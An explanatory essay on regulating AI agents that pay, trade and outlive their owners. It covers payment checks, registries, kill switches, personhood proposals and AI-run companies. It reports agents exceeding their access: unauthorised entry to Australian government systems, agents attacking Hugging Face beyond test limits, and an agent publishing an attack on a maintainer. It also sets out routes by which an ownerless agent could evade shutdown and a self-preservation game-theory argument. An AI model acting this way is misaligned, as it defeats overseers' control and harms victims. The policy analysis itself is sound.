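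In *Response to Consultation*, Erik P criticises the Financial Stability Board's draft for governing institutions but not the individual actions of their agents. He compares these actions to withdrawals from another bank's cash machine, where the banks check the card and the account before the cash comes out and use the record to settle up later. Before an agent acts, he would also check that the customer still consents and that somebody has accepted liability. He says no standards body covers these two conditions.

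Holding payments for human review creates a bottleneck. If agents make 10,000 payments an hour and the checkpoint holds 1% of them, people have to review 100 an hour. At two minutes each, that takes 200 minutes, which is more than three reviewers can do in an hour without a break. According to GOLDAi's *Response to Consultation*, the Financial Stability Board recognises in its draft that live human monitoring doesn't scale. A bank can hold fewer payments, but then its written rules have to be good enough to catch the bad ones.

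*MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading* (Tan, 2026) reports that MAS has released an open-source version of SAFR for companies to experiment with. On 19 November Chia announced that MAS would also develop a common Know Your Agent protocol, through which a customer's agent could give a bank the information the bank needs. The bank would then set the agent's terms and provide a secure channel for it. Until such channels exist, Chia advises customers not to give agents their bank passwords.

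MAS is also planning a test environment for agents that use digital money. In one trial, an agent would monitor a company's cash and upcoming bills and decide when to move funds, according to The Business Times' *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds*. The company would set the agent's mandate, and each bank would decide which of the agent's instructions to accept.

### When every payment is allowed but the total is not

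Checking each payment separately can let through a dangerous series, such as the thousands of $5 payments for market data that add up to $36,000 overnight. A firm can prevent this with a cumulative limit, but a supervisor also has to worry about totals that no single firm or bank can see.

Davidovic and Tourpe warn that agents with similar models and goals could behave alike and strain banks and payment systems. Suppose 10,000 companies use treasury agents built on the same model, and a rumour about a bank leads each agent to withdraw $50,000 on the same morning. Each company has the right to move its money, but together they withdraw $500 million. According to Tan, Chia expects agents to move money faster and for smaller gains.

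The collapse of the US broker Knight Capital in 2012 shows how quickly ordinary transactions can ruin a firm. A technician had copied new trading software to only seven of the firm's eight servers. When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server ran an old program that kept sending orders because it couldn't tell when it had bought or sold enough. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost more than $460 million and needed rescue money from investors within days.

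The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, found in 2013 that Knight had no adequate automatic control to stop orders when the firm's total exposure passed its limits. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails about the fault before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. A supervisor could reasonably conclude that a firm needs software to enforce a limit on its total exposure, since staff may not read an alert.

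However, Knight's program followed fixed instructions, and nobody deceived it. It also repeated the same mistake, whereas a misled agent might make a hundred different payments, each with a plausible purpose. Knight was one firm trading with its own money, so a single limit could have stopped it, but no company can limit the combined withdrawals of 10,000 others.

Davidovic and Tourpe discuss "kill switches" that could be used to interrupt agents before payments become final. An attacker who gained control of a central switch could also stop legitimate payments, so Davidovic and Tourpe prefer several controls in different places, starting with milder responses than a complete shutdown. Delaying payments is also risky, because a company waiting for a held payment may be unable to make its next one.

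Supervisors would first need to know how many firms depend on the same agent. In its response to the Financial Stability Board, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company suggests counting the institutions that share a model or agent platform and measuring how long they take to detect and reverse mistakes. The Bank of England is working with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank on simulated markets to learn which features of agents cause herding. Breeden says the work could also help show whether markets need circuit breakers for faulty AI.

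### The UAE's central control system

The United Arab Emirates has more direct control over the agents it wants to supervise because they work for its own government. It aims to move half of its federal services and operations to AI within two years. According to McMullen's *AI agents enter government, putting identity and accountability to the test*, every federal AI agent must connect to a "control tower" that logs its actions and reasoning for continuous review by people and other AI systems. The first agents already do work ranging from tax auditing to customer support.

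A single logging system for all agents could reveal patterns that separate departments would miss, such as fifty agents making the same tax error. But logging an action doesn't prevent it, and a model's written reasoning may not show why it acted. The log would also combine sensitive information about citizens from the records of many departments, which would make it an attractive target for attackers.

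McMullen, whose company AmanTrue sells controls for agents, wants the government to add verified identities, permissions that it can revoke everywhere at once, and records that an auditor can check without relying on the supplier. She cites an incident in Australia, where an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access in June 2026 to systems behind a government statistics portal. The agency learned of it from OpenAI in September. The agency needed better records of its own systems. A system like the UAE's would not have solved the problem, because the agent wasn't Australia's and would never have connected to it.

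### Privacy, small developers and identity issuers

**Privacy.** Checking every payment produces a detailed record of what people buy, from whom and when. Know Your Agent would link that record to a named customer across every bank and shop that uses the system. McMullen suggests letting an agent prove only that it has authority to pay. This would hide the owner's identity from the shop, but the owner's bank would still need it for money-laundering checks.

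Certification could cost a small developer as much as a large one. An approved identity that cost $3,000 a year would be a negligible expense for a large retailer, but it would equal half of the $6,000 that the purchasing agent can spend.

Lighter checks for small payments would help, and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority plans to explore simpler customer checks, particularly for smaller transactions, according to Hogan Lovells. Criminals could exploit such an exemption by splitting payments across many wallets, so the limit would have to apply to each customer rather than each wallet. Someone would therefore still have to identify the customer, though perhaps only once and at low cost.

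If every bank relied on the same two or three companies to issue agents' identities, one of them could cut a firm's agent off from all its accounts by mistake or for commercial reasons. It could do this because it can revoke an identity everywhere at once, a power that also protects the firm when a thief has the agent's key. Firms would need a quick appeal and the option of moving to another issuer without losing their agent's history.

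Card networks are already writing their own rules for identifying agents and settling disputes. Shaping Tomorrow's *Know Your Agent* (2026) reports that Bank of England staff have asked whether a central authority should require agents to have identities, instead of leaving this to the networks. A public standard with several competing issuers seems better than a private monopoly or a single government register. It would limit any one issuer's power over the toner order while still letting a bank learn whose agent had placed it.

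## Agents without an owner, and proposals to give agents legal status

A bank can use a register to find out whose agent placed an order only while someone is still responsible for that agent. Suppose the small firm's only owner dies, the office manager finds another job, and nobody tells the IT contractor. The office is empty, but the purchasing agent's server stays on, a standing order still moves $500 into its wallet every month, and the agent keeps buying toner.

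An operator can also abandon an agent, hide from the people the agent harms, or deliberately give up control, for example by destroying the only copy of the wallet's key that the agent doesn't hold.

An agent's property usually has a legal owner. If the owner of a firm dies, her shares pass to her heirs and the firm still owns the agent's wallet. An operator who abandons an agent may still be liable for setting it up carelessly. But the heirs may not know that the agent exists, and the operator may be impossible to find. Euractiv's *Estonia to give digital identities to AI agents* mentions a case from February 2026 in which an agent anonymously published an attack on the owner of an open-source software project. The victim of such an attack can't sue until someone identifies the agent's operator.

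RNWY's *DeepMind Researchers Propose Cryptographic Identity for AI Agents* (2026) mentions the BasisOS fraud, in which a person posed as an AI agent and took $531,000. A claim that nobody controls an agent therefore needs evidence, especially if accepting it would let someone avoid paying.

### How long the money lasts

An agent can keep running as long as its income and reserves cover its costs. If it starts with *R* dollars, receives *y* a month and spends *c* a month, then after *t* months it has

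*R* + (*y* − *c*)*t*

If *y* is less than *c*, the money runs out after *R* / (*c* − *y*) months. Otherwise it can last indefinitely.

Suppose the purchasing agent has $500 and stops buying supplies. In this invented budget, it pays $20 a month for its server, $60 for the use of a provider's model, and $5 for its domain name and mailbox, a total of $85. If it ran its own copy of an open model, it would no longer need the provider, but the much more powerful server required would raise the monthly total to $425.

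| Monthly income | Provider's model ($85 a month) | Self-run model ($425 a month) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.9 months | 1.2 months |
| $40 | 11.1 months | 1.3 months |
| $85 | Indefinitely | 1.5 months |
| $500 from the forgotten standing order | Until the transfers stop, and at least 5.9 months more | Until the transfers stop, and at least 1.2 months more |

The last row matters most for an ordinary firm, because an agent doesn't have to earn anything if nobody cancels its allowance. The transfers stop when the firm's account is empty or when the bank learns of the owner's death and freezes the account.

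### Who could switch it off

An agent depends on several companies, and any of them could interrupt it.

| Company | What it can do | What it can't reach |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Switch off the server | Copies on other hosts |
| Model provider | Cancel access to the model | A model the agent runs itself |
| Stablecoin issuer | Freeze the coins at the wallet's address | Tokens that have no issuer, such as bitcoin |
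| Domain registrar | Suspend the agent's web and email address | The program, which can still send requests and payments |

The companies an ownerless agent uses, such as its host and domain registrar, have little reason to act against it while its bills are paid. Someone usually has to report the agent or get a court order first, which requires knowing which companies it uses.

An agent that ran its own model and held its money in bitcoin would be beyond the control of model providers and stablecoin issuers, but its costs would be higher and its savings could halve in value. It would still need a host, because software has to run on somebody's computer. If the host accepted only dollars, the agent would need an exchange, and exchanges generally have to identify their customers. Hadfield and colleagues expect that AIs without a human principal might look for poorly monitored hosts.

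They suggest procedures for freezing accounts linked to rogue agents, but warn that very strict limits on ordinary payments could push agents towards cryptocurrency. Developers could also train models to refuse cryptocurrency unless a human has explicitly told them to use it. That might not stop the purchasing agent, whose dead owner did tell it to use its wallet, unless the instruction had an expiry date.

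### Whether agents can support themselves

There is little public evidence that any agent has covered its running costs from its own earnings. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute tested leading models on the abilities an agent would need to copy itself and keep running without help. The best models could do many of the separate tasks involved, but they struggled with identity checks and setting up copies that would keep working. Models have improved a great deal since, so this result is a poor guide to the newest ones.

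Earning money looks like the harder problem. Andon Market ran on its founders' budget, and the shop in Anthropic's office relied on people to stock its shelves. The median x402 payment address that had ever received money had taken in $3.96 in total, which would keep the purchasing agent running for less than a day and a half. But none of these agents was trying to survive without an owner, and an agent that got its money by theft or fraud wouldn't need a good business.

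People can lose control of an agent without the agent becoming self-sufficient. The agents that attacked Hugging Face acted outside the limits of their test, but they ran on OpenAI's models, so they could be traced to a company that was able to stop them.

### Personhood as a bundle

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) considers an AI that earns enough to pay for its server, outlives its owner and causes harm years later, leaving the victim with nobody to sue. The paper proposes making the agent a legal person for some purposes, without first deciding whether it is conscious or rational.

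In their view, personhood is a bundle of duties and rights that societies put together to solve practical problems, and the parts can be assigned separately. An agent might be able to sign contracts and be liable for breaking them, but have no vote. It would need what they call an address, a stable identity through which people can find, contact and penalise it.

The main precedent for these proposals is maritime law. A ship's owner may be abroad or hidden behind a chain of shell companies, so a claimant can sue the ship itself. A court can "arrest" the ship and sell it to pay the judgment. By analogy, a court could seize an agent's money or its core software.

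Leibo and colleagues also describe the Whanganui River in New Zealand, which became a legal person in 2017. The local Māori people regard the river as an ancestor and have a duty to care for it. A community might one day feel something similar about an AI that had preserved its language and history for generations. A law could give that AI the protection it would need without also giving it the duties that the ownerless agent needs, or the reverse.

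The comparison with ships is weakest on enforcement. Port authorities can detain a ship, but seizing one copy of an agent doesn't stop the other copies, and a court can't sell an agent's bitcoin without the private key. Suing the agent would therefore achieve little unless the court could also reach its host or its money.

Courts can also hear cases against property without treating it as a person. In 2020 the US government brought *United States v. 113 Virtual Currency Accounts* to seize cryptocurrency linked to thefts by North Korean hackers. The government brings such forfeiture cases over crimes, so a toner shop with an unpaid bill could not use one. A law modelled on ship arrest could let the shop pursue the agent's property without granting the agent any rights. RNWY cites a similar objection from Vsevolod Vlaskine, who says the paper never fully justifies choosing personhood over simpler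 alternatives.

### Rights as a reason to cooperate

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein make a different case in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They consider future AI systems whose own goals conflict with people's. If humans can switch off such a system or take whatever it earns, it has little to lose by attacking first. Humans know this and have a reason to act before it does, so each side becomes more likely to attack because it fears the other will.

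Salib and Goldstein would give these systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue over harms. Both sides could then gain from trade and would lose those gains in a conflict. A simplified version uses a standard result about repeated games. Suppose honest trade is worth *v* to the system each month, and it values each following month at a fraction *d* of the one before. Trade is worth more than a single theft of value *g* if

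*v* / (1 − *d*) > *g*

If *v* is $100 and *d* is 0.95, continued trade is worth $2,000, so stealing $1,500 would not be worthwhile but stealing $3,000 would be. Without property rights, *v* may be close to zero, in which case even a small theft is worthwhile.

Under the same inequality, the argument could fail for some systems. A system that could seize a very large amount would have a reason to do so, and one that no longer needed anything from people would gain little from trading with them. Property rights could increase the danger by letting such a system accumulate the wealth that Hadfield and colleagues want to keep from rogue agents. The argument also assumes that the system has lasting goals, but there is little sign that the purchasing agent wants its $500 for anything beyond buying supplies.

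### Who gets the protection, and who gets the punishment

Opponents of legal status think it would mainly benefit people. If an agent is a separate legal person, its owner can collect the profits and leave the agent liable for any claims. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made this argument in 2017, warning that people could use artificial persons to escape their own obligations. For example, a firm could put $500 in its agent's name, let the agent run up $50,000 in debts and leave the creditors with only what remained of the $500.

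The other objection is that a human agent who misbehaves can be sued or prosecuted, while software faces nothing equivalent. Emerging Europe's *Estonia aims to be first to give AI agents official digital IDs* attributes this point to the Georgia Tech professors Mark Riedl and Deven Desai. A company can't go to prison either, but its shareholders lose money when it pays a fine, and its managers can lose their jobs or their liberty. An ownerless agent has nobody who would bear such losses. A fine would reduce the balance in its wallet but might not make it behave better.

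Salib and Goldstein could answer that a system with goals loses something when a court takes its money. That might be true of the systems they have in mind, but it is risky to assume it of today's agents.

Hadfield and colleagues see some benefits in giving agents legal status, since a business may be unwilling to deal with an agent it can't sue. But they think existing law on liability, property and companies may be enough to hold people responsible. This is convincing when there is a firm behind the agent. When nobody can find an owner, legal status would allow people to sue the agent itself, but it might not have the money to compensate them.

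### Companies with nobody in them

An agent may not need a new legal status if it can control an ordinary company. In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern described how this might work in the United States. A person forms a limited liability company (LLC) and signs an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a program decides. The founder, its only member, then resigns. The company can still own property and make contracts, with the program making its decisions.

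Many state laws dissolve an LLC that has had no members for 90 days. Bayern argues that some of these laws let the operating agreement override the rule. The lawyer Matthew Scherer disagrees, and a court might well refuse to let a company continue without members.

Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, agrees in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that such companies are possible but argues that they are dangerous. He expects them to do best in crime, where having no human to arrest is an advantage. A company would also give the program a respectable identity, and US states often don't know who controls the companies they register. Companies run by programs could move to another state if one banned them, and states that compete for registration fees have little reason to refuse them.

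Recent events support LoPucki's point about competition. The investor Mark Cuban has urged US governors to let people incorporate with an AI agent and stablecoins because "First to market makes a killing," according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*. Argentina's government told reporters that its bill is meant to attract automated companies, according to CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans*.

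**Decentralised organisations.** In a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, members usually vote with blockchain tokens, and smart contracts carry out some of the decisions. Wyoming has let DAOs register as LLCs since 2021. Each needs at least one member and a registered agent, a person or company in Wyoming who accepts legal papers for it. A Wyoming DAO dissolves if it takes no action for a year, but this rule wouldn't affect one run by an active AI agent.

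A DAO that never registers can still face a lawsuit. In 2022 a US financial regulator sued Ooki DAO, which had no office, and delivered the court papers through the help chat on its website and a post in its online forum. The judge also required the regulator to serve two founders before the case went ahead. The regulator won by default in 2023, even though the DAO had tried to have nobody in charge.

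### Delaware's draft and Argentina's bill

In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) propose a supervised trial of an "artificial intelligence company". Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, and John Nay runs Norm Ai, a company that turns laws into rules for AI systems. They recall Nay's earlier argument that the laws of several states do not clearly prevent an agent from running a company without a human.

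The Delaware House of Representatives' draft bill *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) describes a company that is nearly the opposite of Bayern's empty company. An agent manages the business, but the company must have exactly one member, which provides its capital. During the trial, this member must be an entity organised in Delaware, such as the small firm. The member must also name a human representative and swear that it can shut the agent down. The company dissolves if it loses its member.

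The draft presumes that the agent knows any fact it can derive from its training and intends the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its actions. A court could therefore hold the company liable without examining the model to establish what the agent knew or intended.

During the trial these companies could deal only with other entities, because the draft's definition of a counterparty leaves out individuals. The agent could order from a toner shop that is a company but apparently couldn't pay a private person to photograph the shopfront.

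The member's protection is harder to assess. Suppose the state sets the minimum capital at $50,000 and the agent causes $2 million of damage. The member isn't liable for the company's debts simply because it is the member, and it has further protection if the company had adequate capital when the harm occurred. The member loses protection if it used the company for fraud or wilful lawbreaking, or if it knew or should have known that the agent was acting outside the company's stated purpose.

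But the draft also requires the member to add money whenever the company needs it to stay adequately capitalised, and lets creditors enforce this duty. Read literally, this could make the member cover the $2 million. A court might read it more narrowly, so lawmakers should clarify the duty before anyone relies on the protection.

James Comer, chair of the US House Oversight Committee, told Delaware's governor that the plan could protect AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless acts, according to TechRadar. Patibanda-Sanchez denies that this is the aim. She says the state is "trying to define where exactly liability lands," as WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’* reports. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out a conflict of interest, because the plan comes from the official who would run the trial and the founder of the company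 building it.

The draft awaits the legislature's return in January 2027, according to Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026). The law would expire after three years unless lawmakers extended it.

Argentina's bill would create an "automated company", which needs no employees for its ordinary operations. President Javier Milei has promoted the idea as a "non-human corporation", but CNA reports that the bill requires a human administrator and makes the company liable for damage caused by its AI. Ámbito's *Javier Milei impulsa proyecto para crear empresas sin trabajadores* reports that the company's name must include the word "Automatizada", which would alert suppliers to its status. DAOs formed under the bill would have to identify their token users.

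The bill was still in committee in late September. Pessarini, in *Milei y su plan de crear un «laboratorio de impunidad artificial»*, reports that the bill leaves out safeguards from the academic proposal behind it, including insurance, an off switch and a committee of humans who share liability. Pablo Serdán, a lawyer she interviews, doubts that anyone could prove malice, because an algorithm has no will. Delaware's presumption of intent would help, but only against the company, not its member.

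| Form | Who holds the assets | Who accepts court papers | Who can dissolve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayern's LLC without members | The company | Its registered agent, while somebody pays for one | The state, for example over unpaid fees; there is no member to do it |
| Wyoming DAO | The company | Its registered agent | Its members or the state |
| Delaware's AI company (draft) | The company | Its registered agent, or else the Secretary of State | Its member, the trial's administrator or a court |
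| Argentina's automated company (bill) | The company | Presumably its human administrator | Presumably its owners or a court, as with other companies |

Each company legally owns its assets, but its agent may have the only key to the wallet. A court can then dissolve the company and still be unable to get at the money in the wallet to pay creditors. Delaware's draft partly deals with this. Its definition of cash appears to exclude stablecoins, so the minimum capital would have to be in a form that a court can reach more easily, such as a bank balance.

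### Laws that rule personhood out

Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to AI, along with animals and natural features such as rivers. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and in 2024 Utah barred its government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person. Lawmakers in other states have introduced similar bills. According to an official text quoted by Euractiv, European Union law gives AI systems no legal personality, so somebody else must answer for their actions.

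These laws would prevent a state from making the purchasing agent itself a legal person. They don't obviously prevent an agent from running a company, because the company is the legal person. Ohio's House Bill 469, as introduced in September 2025, would address this gap by also barring AI systems from owning property or serving as company directors or officers.

### Registration, bonds, guardians and a ban

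Estonia is trying to give agents an official identity without legal status. In June 2026, the Estonian Government announced that the country would develop "AI ID codes" for agents with limited powers (*Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents*). Emerging Europe noted that the announcement gave no start date and did not specify who pays when an agent makes a mistake.

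Liina Vahtras, who runs e-Residency, Estonia's programme for foreign entrepreneurs, describes a current proposal in *Before we power businesses with AI agents*. A person would receive a registered number that they could link to one or more agents, and would be liable for what those agents did. Shops and banks could also see whether a person or a machine had acted.

Vahtras describes a voluntary registration system. Making it compulsory would cover more agents, but an operator who wants to hide could still ignore it or register under a false name. Werbach, in *Agents, Inc*, also proposes registration, and points out that the law needs both someone to hold responsible and money available for disputes.

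A bond could provide that money, a named guardian could take the place of a missing owner, and the law could ban leaving an agent running with no one responsible for it.

| Rule | If the owner dies | If the owner hides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory registration | The register can suspend the agent's number once it learns of the death | Investigators have a name, if the owner registered honestly | Dishonest operators stay out |
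| Bond | The money remains available | Victims can claim without finding the owner | It doesn't stop the agent |
| Named guardian | The guardian takes over or shuts the agent down | The guardian has to answer | Few people would accept the risk cheaply |
| Ban on ownerless operation | Heirs and hosts must stop the agent when they find out | A court can order the host to stop it | Hosts abroad may ignore the order |

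A bond can also be too small. If the purchasing agent had a $1,000 bond and owed ten shops $300 each, each shop would get back only a third of its money. A guardian could limit the damage by stopping the agent early, but only with access to the server and the wallet. Someone who lends their name for a small fee and has neither could not stop it.

An agent can't be relied on to obey a ban on ownerless agents, so the law would have to apply to operators who deliberately give up control and to hosts that keep an agent running after a warning. The ban could also end harmless projects, such as an archive that a dead programmer's agent still maintains, unless someone adopted them.

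Regular renewal would deal with agents left ownerless by accident, and would take little effort. Once a year, a living person would have to confirm that they were still responsible for the agent. If nobody did, the register would suspend the agent's number and its host would switch it off. Criminals would evade this rule, but a purchasing agent whose owner had died would stop placing orders within a year, even if everyone had forgotten about it.
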